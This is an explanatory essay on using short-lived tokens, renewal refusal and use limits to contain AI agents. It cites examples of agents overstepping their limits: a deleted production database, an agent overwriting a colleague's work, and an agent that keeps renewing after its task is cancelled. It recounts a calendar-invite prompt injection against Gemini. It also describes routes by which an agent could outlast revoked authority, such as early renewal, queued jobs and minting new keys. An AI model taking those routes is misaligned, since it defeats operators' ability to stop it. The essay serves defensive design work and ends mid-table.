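# Short-lived credentials as a containment mechanism: token lifetime, renewal checks and limits on self-renewal

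## Credentials, issuers and expiry

A credential is data that a program, device or person presents to show that it may do something. Passwords, certificates and the strings of characters that web services call tokens are all credentials. A short-lived credential expires minutes or hours after it is created. Services then stop accepting it, and its holder has to obtain a new one or go without. Engineers use short lifetimes to limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, and some now propose them as a way to contain AI agents, which are programs built on language models that call other software on someone's behalf. Whether short lifetimes contain an agent depends on who decides if the credential is replaced. An agent that can always get a new one by asking keeps the same authority after each expiry.

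Many agents use credentials that have no expiry date. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) puts the share of organisations that run their agents on shared API keys at 45.6 percent. These keys are secret strings that usually stay valid until somebody replaces them by hand.

### The parties, and an agent to follow

The principal is the program, device, agent or person whose authority a credential proves. The issuer is the service that creates and renews credentials, and the verifier is the service that checks a credential before it allows an action. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, calls these roles the client, authorization server and resource server, and adds a resource owner, who grants the access. In its example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing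 site. Instead of giving the printing service her password, she logs in at an issuer that the photo site trusts, and the issuer gives the printing service a token for the photos.

A single call by an AI agent can involve several principals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) ranks five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools they call. In a well-built system, authority can only shrink as it passes down these layers, so the agent's authority is always delegated by someone else.

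In an invented example, a software engineer gives a coding agent a six-hour task. The agent is allowed to write to one repository (where a team keeps its source code) and to deploy (put a new version into service). It makes 10 calls a second, or 216,000 over the task. Its token has a lifetime (T, the time from issue to expiry) of 15 minutes, and the agent renews it every 7.5 minutes, halfway through that lifetime. Over six hours, the agent uses 48 tokens, the first one and 47 renewals.

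### The life of one token

At noon the engineer approves the task. The agent proves its identity to the issuer, presents the approval (which Hardt calls an authorization grant) and receives a token in return. The token contains the agent's name, the actions the agent may take, the services that should accept the token, and an expiry time of 12:15. The issuer digitally signs these fields with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if any field has been changed. This protection matters most for the expiry time. The companion document on bearer tokens, also titled *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), lists an attacker who edits a token to extend its validity among the threats, and suggests putting the validity time inside the protected part.

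The agent attaches the token to every call. Each time, the repository's server checks the signature, checks that the token is meant for this server and covers this action, and compares the expiry time with its own clock. It does this without contacting the issuer, and performs the write if every check passes.

At 12:07:30 the agent gets a second token from the issuer, valid until 12:22:30. Renewal doesn't change the first token, which still works until 12:15, so the agent has time to retry if the issuer is briefly down. If the agent presents the first token at 12:16, the server refuses it with an error. Jones and Hardt's sample error has the description "The access token expired". The agent last renews at 17:52:30, so the final token remains valid for seven and a half minutes after the task ends.

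In OAuth, the agent usually renews its short-lived access token with a refresh token, which lasts longer. It shows the access token to services but sends the refresh token only to the issuer. Jones and Hardt's sample response includes both, with an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, consider this arrangement a benefit because it lets issuers keep access tokens short-lived and narrow in scope. They also warn that refresh tokens are attractive targets for theft, because each one represents all the access granted to the client. A thief who can use the agent's refresh token can get new access tokens at will, so the 15-minute lifetime no longer limits how long the thief has access. Issuers can replace the refresh token at every use, which helps them detect a copy.

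Sources differ on how long a short-lived credential lasts. Jones and Hardt recommend one hour or less for bearer tokens, while IDPro, an association of identity professionals, uses the term for anything that expires within minutes or hours. An agent that makes ten calls a second can make 600 calls in a minute and 36,000 in an hour.

### What a valid token proves

A bearer token works for whoever holds a copy of it. A bound token, which Lodderstedt and colleagues call sender-constrained, works only if the sender proves that it controls a particular private key. In the usual process they describe, the issuer ties the token to the client's key, for instance by recording a fingerprint of the public key. On each use, the client proves that it has the private key, either while setting up the encrypted connection or by signing a small message. The verifier compares the key with the fingerprint and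 checks that the proof is not a replay of an old one. Stealing the token alone is therefore not enough to use it. A thief who also takes the private key can use the token, and Lodderstedt and colleagues say this can happen when the client software is corrupted.

*From Persistent to Ephemeral*, a practitioner's post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, objects to giving AI agents bearer tokens because anyone who obtains a token can use it, and because tokens suit programs whose behaviour their makers can predict, which agents are not. Binding a token to a key held by the agent addresses theft but not unpredictable behaviour, since an agent that does something foolish with its own key still signs the request correctly.

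Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorization determines whether that caller may take a particular action. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a given request. Suppose an engineer's coding agent decides to tidy up by overwriting a colleague's unfinished work. The token is correctly signed, has not expired and permits writes, so the server cannot tell from it that the engineer never asked for this change. Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about workload credentials, which identify a running process. They write that such a credential "authenticates the container and not the content".

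The post recommends issuing a new credential for each task and ending it when the task ends, and its sample policy sets a lifetime of 30 minutes. Both work for short jobs, but the coding agent's task takes six hours. A credential that lasts for the whole task would be valid for all six hours, while a 30-minute credential would expire with most of the work unfinished and have to be renewed repeatedly. The post doesn't specify what should make the issuer refuse a renewal.

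### Expiry and revocation

At 13:02 the engineer sees that the agent is damaging the repository. The agent last renewed its token at 13:00. She can ask the issuer to revoke the current token, which means cancelling it before it expires, or to refuse the next renewal and let the token expire at 13:15.

Revocation, when it works, is faster than waiting for a token to expire. But revoking a token doesn't change the copy in the agent's memory, and its signature still verifies. The repository's server therefore has to learn of the revocation, either from a message sent by the issuer or by checking the token's status itself. OAuth allows for such checks. In Hardt's framework, a token may contain the authorization itself in verifiable form, or it may be only an identifier that the verifier uses to look the authorization up. If it is an identifier, the issuer can delete the record, and the next lookup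 fails. This makes the server depend on the lookup service for up to ten calls a second from this one agent.

If the network between the server and the issuer fails, the server receives no revocation messages and cannot look up a token's status. It must either refuse every call, which also stops everyone else's legitimate work, or accept tokens that the issuer may have cancelled. Expiry avoids this choice because the server needs only the date in the token and its own clock. An attacker who blocks messages can suppress a revocation but cannot make a token last longer, and an agent that cannot reach the issuer cannot renew.

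A weakness of expiry is that it doesn't come early when someone decides to withdraw authority. The residual window is the time between that decision and the last moment at which a verifier still accepts the credential, which is 13 minutes here. Expiry also depends on the server's clock. If that clock runs ten minutes slow, every token lasts ten minutes too long.

### Leases

Computer scientists faced this problem in file storage long before there were agents to contain. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) considers workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. Local copies reduce network traffic, but a workstation may keep using an old copy after someone has changed the original. The paper's solution is the lease, a contract that gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server will not let anyone change the file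 without that workstation's approval.

In Gray and Cheriton's example, a workstation runs a typesetting program and takes a ten-second lease on its file. If the user runs the program again five seconds later, the workstation uses its copy without contacting the server, but after ten seconds it has to check first. When somebody installs a new version, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If one has crashed or lost its network connection, the server waits for that lease to expire and then proceeds, without having to find out what happened to the machine. Gray and Cheriton saw this as a general method of drawing conclusions from elapsed time, "possibly in the absence of communication".

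The later version of the Andrew file system in effect granted leases that never expired and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes, which amounts to revocation by message. If a notification was lost, the server went ahead with the change anyway, and the workstation could keep using stale data. Andrew's designers limited this problem by having workstations poll the server every ten minutes.

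Another of their techniques is even closer to a short-lived credential. For system files that every machine uses, the server periodically broadcasts an extension of all the machines' leases. To change such a file, the server leaves its lease out of the next broadcast and waits for the existing leases to expire, so no machine has to receive a cancellation. In their model of the V operating system, even a ten-second lease on files that only one machine uses cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be if workstations asked the server at every read.

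The analogy between leases and credentials fails on who enforces expiry, which is the point that matters most for containment. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the leaseholder tracks the time itself and stops using its copy when the term ends. They assume that machines crash and networks lose messages, but not that a machine ignores the end of its lease. They acknowledge that a workstation with a slow clock may keep using a lease that has expired on the server. An attacker, or an agent with reasons to continue, can't be trusted to enforce its own expiry. With credentials, the verifier checks expiry, so a token ends without the holder's cooperation, though the holder's request may still be enough to get a new one. Even in 1989, a workstation could request extensions ahead of time, and Gray and Cheriton note that an idle one would keep requesting them for files nobody was reading.

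### Five test cases

Renewal can go wrong for the engineer in five ways, and a scheme that handles one of them well may be useless against another.

**(a) The token is copied elsewhere.** The agent is behaving properly, but someone else uses a copy of its token from another machine. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe several ways a token can be stolen, including through a breached server that had received it and a counterfeit service that tricks the client into sending it.

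**(b) An attacker controls the host.** The attacker can run their own code on the agent's machine, read the token and request renewals in the agent's name. Even if the private key is stored in hardware and cannot be exported, the attacker can use the hardware to sign with the key while they control the host.

**(c) The agent itself acts outside its task.** No theft is involved. The cause may be prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. Unmitigated Risk recounts a demonstration in which researchers at Tel Aviv University planted instructions for Google's Gemini in a calendar invitation. Days later the user said "thank you" and the assistant operated smart-home devices. Fresh credentials, which the post uses this example to argue for, would not have helped by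 themselves, because the instructions were in the assistant's memory and it could have followed them with a new token as easily as with the old one. The agent's own aims can also take it outside its task, as when an agent told to improve a system's performance deletes the database.

**(d) The owner has stopped the task but the agent runs on.** The engineer cancels the job at 14:00, but the agent's process never receives the signal. The agent is running genuine software on a clean host and using its own key. It requests a new token every seven and a half minutes, just as the idle workstation keeps renewing its leases.

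**(e) The party that grants renewal is compromised.** This party may be the issuer or a person whose approval the issuer relies on. Lodderstedt and colleagues exclude from their threat model an attacker who fully controls the token endpoint, the address where clients collect their tokens. They reason that such an attacker represents a misconfigured address, which clients can avoid by reading the issuer's published settings. That is fair for misconfiguration, but it does not cover a break-in at the issuer itself, where an intruder can sign a token for any principal with any end date.

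## How a token's lifetime limits harm, and what a short one costs

When the engineer sees the damage at 13:02 and tells the issuer to refuse the next renewal, the agent's token still has 13 minutes to run, enough for 7,800 more calls at 10 calls a second. If she had acted just after the 13:00 renewal, the agent would have had the full 15 minutes, or 9,000 calls.

### The v·T bound

Suppose a principal makes at most v calls a second, with a token that lasts T seconds. The worst moment to refuse renewal is just after the issuer has granted one, because the principal then holds a token with its whole life ahead of it. So

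calls after refusal ≤ v × T

For the coding agent this is 10 × 900, or 9,000 calls. In a real system, the server's clock may run e seconds slow, and the server may save work by caching the result of a token check and using it for up to c seconds after the token expires. The bound then becomes v × (T + e + c). With a clock 30 seconds slow and a one-minute cache, the agent's bound rises to 9,900 calls.

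An agent that renews after a fraction f of its token's lifetime T always holds a token between zero and fT seconds old, so the time left is between (1−f)T and T. If the decision to refuse renewal comes at a random moment, every value in that range is equally likely and the average is (1−f/2)T. The coding agent renews halfway through, so it has between 7.5 and 15 minutes left, and 11.25 on average. That is enough for between 4,500 and 9,000 calls, and 6,750 on average. The older token that overlaps with the new one makes no difference, since it expires first.

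It's safer to plan with the maximum, because an agent trying to continue could ignore the schedule. It could renew every few seconds and always hold a token with nearly 15 minutes left, unless the issuer refuses early renewals.

The bound covers only calls made after someone refuses renewal, which may be long after the trouble started. If the agent had begun damaging the repository at 12:50, it would have made 7,200 calls by 13:02, and a shorter lifetime would not have prevented any of them, because the issuer was still renewing the token. If nobody notices, the agent makes all 216,000 calls of its six-hour task. The bound also leaves out jobs that a call has started and that no longer need the token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes this gap.

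Short lifetimes work best against a thief who has copied a token but cannot renew it (case a), because the token expires even if nobody notices the theft. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, calculates that replacing a 90-day key with a 15-minute token cuts the time a thief can use it by a factor of 8,640. That figure is correct for a thief who cannot renew the token, but it doesn't apply to an agent that misbehaves while its renewals are still approved. Such an agent has the same authority with either credential until somebody intervenes.

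The thief's v may be much larger than the agent's 10 calls a second. A thief sending 1,000 calls a second could make 900,000 before a new 15-minute token expired, so limiting the rate of calls at the server lowers the bound as much as shortening the token's lifetime does. GitGuardian also mentions intruders who moved from the first system they entered to another in less than a minute, so a 15-minute token would give them plenty of time.

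### Scope, and the one call that is enough

Some calls do more harm than others. If h is the harm done by the worst call a token permits, the total harm after refusal is at most v × T × h. The token's lifetime sets T, and its scope (the actions and places it covers) sets h.

If the coding agent's token covers only one repository, all 9,000 of the agent's possible calls go to that repository, and the team can restore most of what they change from its history. If the token covers all 200 of a company's repositories, the agent can make 45 changes to each. Halving the token's lifetime would halve the number of changes, while limiting the token to one repository would protect the other 199.

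Surapani and colleagues consider a stable identity record combined with short-lived, narrow authority the strongest pattern. For tasks that last hours, GitGuardian suggests a separate credential for each stage, and thinks this separation improves security more than the short lifetime does. The coding agent could hold a token that only lets it write to the repository, then get a second one for deployment when the work is ready. If it went wrong in the first five hours, it could still damage the repository but couldn't deploy anything.

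No usable lifetime protects against a single destructive call. At 10 calls a second, T would have to be under a tenth of a second to keep v × T below one, and the token might expire on its way to the server. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) describes how an AI coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database, and treats this as damage that grows with v × T. The incident fits h better, because deleting a database can take one command. An agent that sends one command an hour can do it as thoroughly as one that sends a hundred a second.

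### Counting uses instead of minutes

Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, wants to replace the time limit with a limit on uses. The issuer grants n operations with each credential. Every operation lowers a counter, and at zero the agent has to ask for a new credential, which the issuer refuses if it has withdrawn the agent's authority. The agent can therefore make at most n calls after the withdrawal, however fast it works. Credentials that run out with use are older than AI agents, and *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) cites work by Bowers and colleagues on "consumable credentials".

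To compare this with other methods, Parakhin wrote a simulation that runs in steps called ticks, which can represent any length of time that suits the system. In the main scenario, one agent updates sales records at 100 operations a tick. The issuer withdraws the agent's authority at tick 0, and the simulation counts the operations the agent still completes over the next 120 ticks.

| Strategy | What ends the agent's authority | Calculation | Unauthorized operations |
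|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | A message from the issuer | 100 × 5 ticks of network delay | 500 |
| Lazy | A check every 23 ticks | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Lease | Expiry after 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Use limit | The 50th operation | n = 50 | 50 |

Parakhin ran each strategy ten times and got the same figure every time, because nothing in this scenario is random. The match between calculation and result shows only that the program does the arithmetic correctly, though Parakhin takes it as proof that the bounds are exact. The main finding, a 120-fold reduction when a use limit replaces a lease, is 6,000 divided by 50, and both numbers follow from settings that Parakhin chose. With a limit of 6,000 uses, the two strategies would have produced the same figure. The figure for the lazy strategy assumes one tick of network delay, but the paper's table of settings gives five for this scenario,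 which would make the figure 2,800.

A use limit is stricter than a lifetime only if n is smaller than v × T. In the paper's banking scenario, the two limits are about equally strict. Ten agents, linked by three levels of delegation, each act with a probability of one half at every tick. The lease lasts 120 ticks and the use limit is 60 operations, which an agent takes about 120 ticks to use up. The results were also close, with an average of 29.9 unauthorized operations under the lease and 32.3 under the use limit. Eager messages allowed the fewest, at 14.9.

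In the third scenario, a monitor notices a burst of unusual activity and automatically withdraws the agents' authority. Parakhin reports a 184-fold advantage for the use limit, with 16.0 operations against 2,950.8. But the lease in this scenario lasts 3,000 ticks and the simulation stops after 300, so no lease could have expired. A comparison with a 30-tick lease would have been a better test of expiry.

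The simulated agents also count their own uses of a credential and request a new one when none remain. An agent under an attacker's control can stop counting, so in a real system the verifier has to keep the count. The same objection applies to Gray and Cheriton's workstations, which kept their own time.

A use limit is harder to enforce when several servers accept the agent's token. If three servers each count to 50 separately, the agent gets 150 uses. The servers need one shared count that survives a crash, and they have to update it in a single step so that two simultaneous calls can't both take the last use. Every call then depends on the service that keeps the count, whereas they can check expiry without one.

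Counting uses per token isn't enough either. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a bank transfer. A user confirms one payment of $500, and the issuer creates a token that works once. The payment goes through but the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. If the issuer has a record of only the first token, it creates a second one, and the user pays twice even though each token worked only once.

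Xu and colleagues tested three families of language models on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes of this kind, in 10,152 runs, and found that agents often repeated effectively the same call. Their remedy keeps a lasting record of the user's confirmation and of how many uses remain, whichever token the agent presents. The system marks one use as taken before each action. If the agent retries, it sends the same identifying key, and a bank that recognises the key returns the earlier result without paying again. If the bank ignores such keys, the system can limit how many calls it lets through but not how many payments the bank makes. A plain ledger on a server, with the same records, gave the same protection as their special token, so the guarantee comes from the stored record.

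Limiting uses also requires more frequent renewals. With a limit of 50 uses, the coding agent would need a new credential every five seconds, or 4,320 over its task, compared with 48 under the 15-minute lifetime. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2 percent of operations for n = 50 and 10 percent for n = 10, assuming a renewal takes one tick. Neither figure includes the overhead of the shared counter, because the simulated agents count their own uses.

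Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about 10 operations a second should not hold time-limited credentials. The coding agent is right at that threshold. The simulation doesn't support such a general rule, because it leaves out the main drawback. A use limit also doesn't reduce h. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could pick the n most damaging operations, and 50 deletions may be enough to cause serious harm.

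Limits on the number of uses seem most worthwhile for rare, high-stakes actions, such as the payments Xu and colleagues studied. For the coding agent, that would mean a single-use token for deployment and an ordinary 15-minute token for its thousands of writes. The deployment token should also have an expiry time, because without one it would still work a year later if it hadn't been used.

### What renewal asks of the issuer

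Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals. If a token lasts T seconds and each agent renews after a fraction f of that time, each agent contacts the issuer every fT seconds, and N agents make N/(fT) renewals a second. If the issuer goes down, the first tokens to expire are those that were about to be renewed, which have (1−f)T seconds left. All the agents can therefore keep working through any outage shorter than that.

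The table gives the figures for 10,000 agents that renew halfway through a token's lifetime. The last column is for a single agent making 10 calls a second.

| Lifetime | Renewals a second | Outage that all agents survive | Most calls after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 67 | 150 seconds | 3,000 |
| 15 minutes | 22 | 7.5 minutes | 9,000 |
| 1 hour | 5.6 | 30 minutes | 36,000 |

Shortening a token's lifetime from one hour to five minutes cuts the longest possible period of misuse by a factor of twelve. It also multiplies the issuer's load by twelve, and any issuer outage longer than two and a half minutes will now stop some agents. The same arithmetic applies to credentials that depend on a heartbeat, a regular signal from whatever controls the agent.

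The third column also gives the shortest time a refused agent can keep working. An honest agent that gets no response from the issuer and a harmful agent that is refused renewal can both keep working until their tokens expire. An operator who wants agents to keep working through a 30-minute outage therefore has to accept that an agent she is trying to stop may have at least 30 minutes left.

Changing f improves some of these figures and worsens others. If the coding agents renewed two-thirds of the way through a 15-minute token, the load would fall from 22 to 17 renewals a second. The average number of calls after refusal would fall from 6,750 to 6,000, though the worst case would still be 9,000. But the agents would survive only five minutes of outage.

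These averages assume that renewals are spread evenly over time. If a scheduler starts all 10,000 agents at nine o'clock with five-minute tokens, 10,000 requests arrive at 9:02:30. An outage also bunches requests together. After the issuer has been down for 150 seconds, every agent on a five-minute token is overdue, and all of them may request renewal at once when it recovers. With one-hour tokens, only about 830 would be overdue. Agents can avoid the worst of these spikes by adding a random delay to their renewal times.

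An issuer's capacity is limited, though the limit is usually far above these numbers. Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit that issues free web certificates, which prove to a browser that it has reached the genuine site. Let's Encrypt (2021) calculated that replacing 200 million certificates within a day in an emergency would take 600 million digital signatures. A pair of its older signing devices could produce 2,200 a second, or about 190 million a day, less than a third of the number needed.

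A rate of 67 renewals a second is far below 2,200 signatures a second, so signing is unlikely to limit a fleet of 10,000 agents. Deciding whether to approve each renewal is the harder limit, because at that rate the issuer can apply a rule but nobody can review individual cases.

### Clocks, long tasks and spare keys

Clock errors matter more as lifetimes shrink. A server clock that is one minute slow adds 20 percent to the life of a five-minute token and less than 2 percent to that of a one-hour token. A fast clock makes the server reject tokens that are still valid. If an agent renews each token after a fraction f of its lifetime T, its calls don't fail until the clock is more than (1−f)T fast, because the agent stops using each token with that much time left. With renewal halfway through, that margin is seven and a half minutes for 15-minute tokens and two and a half minutes for five-minute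 tokens.

Under industry rules, a short-lived certificate can last up to seven days. Let's Encrypt's last 160 hours, eight hours less than the limit. According to a reply in the forum thread *Questions regarding "Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025"*, the service wanted a margin for errors in date arithmetic. It had once issued 90-day certificates that were valid for one second too long.

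A task that outlasts its token can fail in the middle. Suppose the coding agent is three hours into its work and deploying a new version. It updates the database, but its renewal fails because the issuer is down. The token expires and the server refuses the next step, leaving the old program running on the new database. GitGuardian lists partial writes, repeated actions and difficulty working out which steps to replay among the results of a failed refresh. The agent can reduce the risk by checking how much time is left before it starts steps that belong together, and renewing first if necessary. Deliberately refusing renewal can also leave an operation unfinished, so an engineer who stops an agent this way may have to complete or undo its last operation by hand.

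Each renewal adds another chance of such a failure. Suppose one renewal in a thousand fails for good. With one-hour tokens, the six-hour task needs 11 renewals and has about a 1 percent chance of being interrupted. That chance rises to 4.6 percent with 15-minute tokens, which need 47 renewals, and to about 13 percent with five-minute tokens, which need 143. Retries would lower all three percentages, and leaving time for them is one reason to renew well before expiry.

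After a few such interruptions, teams are tempted to give the agent a spare key that doesn't expire. GitGuardian describes teams that keep a longer-lived credential in reserve because their refresh process is fragile. The spare key removes the protection of the short lifetime, because T in the bound is the longest lifetime of any credential the agent can reach. If a 90-day key with the same permissions sits in a file next to the 15-minute token, the bound rises from 9,000 calls to almost 78 million. An attacker who controls the host (case b) will look for such a file.

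The Shai-Hulud 2 malware spread through packages that programmers install and collected the credentials on each machine it reached. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed the data taken from 6,943 machines and counted 33,185 different credentials, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Of the machines, 59 percent were servers that build and release software automatically, where a team might well run a coding agent.

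### Web certificates get shorter

The largest experiment with shorter lifetimes is on the web. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate from 398 days to 47. Helme reports that the limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029.

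Certificate issuers voted 25 to 0 for the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), with five abstentions, and all four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. One of the ballot's arguments is that a certificate reflects the facts when it was issued, and is more likely to be wrong as it ages because domains change hands and keys end up with other people. The ballot therefore also reduces how long an issuer may rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10, so that a new certificate can't rest on year-old evidence.

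Its other main argument is that revocation doesn't work well enough at this scale. Issuers fail to revoke some bad certificates and revoke others too late. Browsers must check a certificate's status with a third party, sometimes dozens of times for a single page, and may stop checking when responses are slow. The ballot calls expiry dates, which browsers check for themselves, "incredibly reliable". *Leases* made the same case for expiry over revocation, and the ballot supports it with experience from the whole web.

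Let's Encrypt also offers much shorter-lived certificates, which last six days and became generally available in January 2026. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that when someone steals a site's private key, many browsers don't detect that the certificate has been revoked, and visitors can remain exposed for as long as 90 days. But the six-day certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because many site owners haven't fully automated renewal or aren't comfortable with such a short lifetime.

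Let's Encrypt certificates have lasted 90 days by default since 2015. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says this was short enough to push people towards automation but long enough for them to renew by hand. The choice depended on what site owners could manage as well as on how long a thief might use a key. *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, from the Internet Security Research Group, which runs Let's Encrypt, says the default will drop to 64 days in February 2027 and to 45 days a year later. It advises renewing about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life and setting up an alarm for missed renewals.

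The formula for renewal load applies here too. Feisty Duck, which publishes books and a newsletter on web encryption, points out that sites renew a 90-day certificate every 60 days but would want to renew a six-day one at least every three days, which is 20 times as often. It thinks daily renewal, at 60 times as often, would be wiser because there is so little room for error. ISRG (2024) also expected a possible 20-fold increase and could imagine having to issue 100 million certificates a day at some point in the next decade. It issued ten million on its busy days in 2025 (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*).

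TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained from the vote, warned that short lifetimes might lead sites that fail to automate renewal to return to unencrypted HTTP. AppViewX, which quotes the warning in *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, has a reason to repeat it because it sells software that automates certificates. Still, the concern resembles the one about spare keys. People who find renewal too much trouble may choose something less safe than a long-lived credential.

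Web certificates provide only partial evidence about how short-lived credentials would work for AI agents. Renewal can be automated for hundreds of millions of sites, and a body with decades of experience with revocation prefers to rely on expiry. But certificate lifetimes are still measured in days. They protect visitors against stolen keys and outdated certificates, but a site that misbehaves can keep renewing for as long as it controls its domain.

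### Credentials that never expire in practice

Web certificate lifetimes are getting shorter, but many other credentials last for years. GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub and found 28.65 million new secrets there in 2025. It also retests secrets that it confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70 percent of them still worked in January 2025, and over 64 percent in January 2026. Anyone who found a key in that last group could have used it for about four years. The share is higher for more recent leaks, at 77 percent for secrets from 2025. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of causing an outage by replacing a key that some forgotten program depends on.

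GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets and managing credentials, so it benefits from alarming figures. GitGuardian claims in a heading that 64 percent of the secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid, but the figure covers only secrets that worked when it tested them. A 15-minute token published by accident would usually have expired before any test, so it would not have been counted. The measurements therefore show how long leaked long-lived secrets stay valid, not what share of all credentials is long-lived. GitGuardian also reports that 60.4 percent of the problems flagged among its customers were secrets kept past their replacement date, but this is a share of flagged problems rather than of all credentials.

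Coding agents added to the leaks, at least for a while. In 2025, 3.2 percent of public code changes co-written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret, compared with 1.5 percent of all changes. By December, Claude Code's rate had fallen to about that of human programmers.

Agent communication protocols do little to enforce short token lifetimes. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares three of them. Google's A2A doesn't enforce token expiry, so someone who steals a token could repeat a hotel booking hours later. ACP, a standard developed under the Linux Foundation, recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them, and it relies on outside clocks to determine when they expire. CORAL, which handles payments between agents on a blockchain, sets a default lifetime of 24 hours. At the coding agent's pace, that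 is long enough for 864,000 calls. Louck and colleagues tested implementations of ACP and CORAL but assessed A2A from the literature, and all three protocols may have changed since November 2025.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep memory and permissions over long periods, found almost nothing on ending a token when the authority behind it lapses. Most of the work it covers treats credentials as something to configure once and then leave alone.

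### Choosing a lifetime

The formulas set one upper limit and two lower limits on the token lifetime T. If the owner can accept at most C calls after a refusal, T can be at most C/v. If agents have to keep working through an issuer outage of D seconds, T must be at least D/(1−f). If the issuer can handle R renewals a second, T must be at least N/(fR).

Suppose the engineer's company has 10,000 agents that renew their tokens halfway through each lifetime, an issuer that can handle 50 renewals a second, and outages that last up to five minutes. Tokens must last at least 400 seconds to keep renewals within the issuer's capacity, and at least 10 minutes so that agents can keep working through an outage. If the company can tolerate 9,000 calls from a runaway agent, any lifetime from 10 to 15 minutes is acceptable.

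If the company can accept only 1,000 calls, the lifetime must be no more than 100 seconds, which is too short to last through a five-minute outage. It then has to change something other than T. It could slow the agents to one call a second, which would allow a lifetime of over 16 minutes. It could also make the issuer more reliable, or have the servers check each token online so that a cancelled one stops working almost at once.

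Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, favour online checking in most cases and consider the extra delay acceptable now that networks are everywhere. Their example is a group of agents booking a holiday, which makes few calls. With 10,000 agents each making 10 calls a second, online checking would require 100,000 lookups a second, compared with 67 renewals a second for five-minute tokens. A company could reserve lookups for deployments and other calls with a high h, and rely on expiry for the rest.

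GitGuardian recommends token lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for assistants that work alongside a user, 15 to 60 minutes for routine background jobs, and 1 to 6 hours for some stages of long autonomous work. It offers these as general good practice, without measurements to support them. The lifetimes are based on how long each kind of agent needs to run, so an agent that works unsupervised for hours gets the longest token. With a six-hour token, the coding agent would never have to renew during its task, so the engineer's refusal at 13:02 would have no effect.

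## What keeps working after a credential expires

At 13:02 the engineer tells the issuer to refuse the coding agent's next renewal, but the agent's current token is valid until 13:15. At 13:14 the agent asks the company's deployment service to release a new version of the program. The token is still valid, so the service accepts the request and queues it behind other teams' releases. At 13:24 a worker program takes the job from the queue and installs the new version using its own credential. The release goes live nine minutes after the agent's token expired and 22 minutes after the engineer withdrew the agent's authority.

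Everything worked correctly. The service checked the token when the request arrived, and the token was still valid. Expiry takes effect only when a verifier checks the token, and none did after 13:14. The v × T bound also leaves out the release, because it counts only the agent's calls.

At 13:24 the worker needs to check whether the engineer's approval still stands, and checking the agent's token again wouldn't show that. The token that came with the job would have expired even if the agent had been behaving well and had since renewed, so this check would make the service refuse every job that waited too long in the queue. Surapani and colleagues describe how a token may outlast its task or expire while the task is legitimately under way.

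### What can outlast a token

The simplest case is a connection that stays open after the token expires. A server may check the token only when an agent connects, then accept everything sent over that connection. If the coding agent opens a database session at 13:14, it could keep sending commands all afternoon. The server can prevent this by closing the session when the token expires or by checking the agent's authority before each command.

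Queued jobs run once, but a scheduled job can run every night until somebody deletes it. Webhooks, which call an address whenever a particular event occurs, and automatic retries last just as long. All of them usually run under the credential of the system that carries them out, so they no longer use the agent's token.

According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel requests the agent has already submitted, and preventing their effects requires the cooperation of the service executing them. For instance, a provider may hold a reservation and later turn it into a purchase without checking the token again.

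An agent can also use a valid token to obtain another credential. If the coding agent's token lets it change the repository's settings, the agent could add a new access key there, and that key would keep working after 13:15 unless the issuer had set it to expire with the token.

Finally, expiry does not undo the changes the agent has already made. *Always-On Agents* found almost no work on tracing which credential permitted which change, or on reversing changes after the authority for them has ended. Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint can make matters worse, because the restored agent tends to word its requests slightly differently and a service may treat a repeated payment as a new one.

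### Stop buttons in agent frameworks

The engineer could also try to stop the agent directly. Most agents run inside a framework, a software library that passes the model's requests to tools and usually offers ways to pause, cancel or time-limit a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether actions still take effect after someone uses these controls. He wrote small programs for six frameworks, without a language model, and logged exactly when each action happened.

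| What the operator does | What can still happen | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses the run to decide on an action | A parallel action takes effect during the pause | All five frameworks that can ask for approval beforehand |
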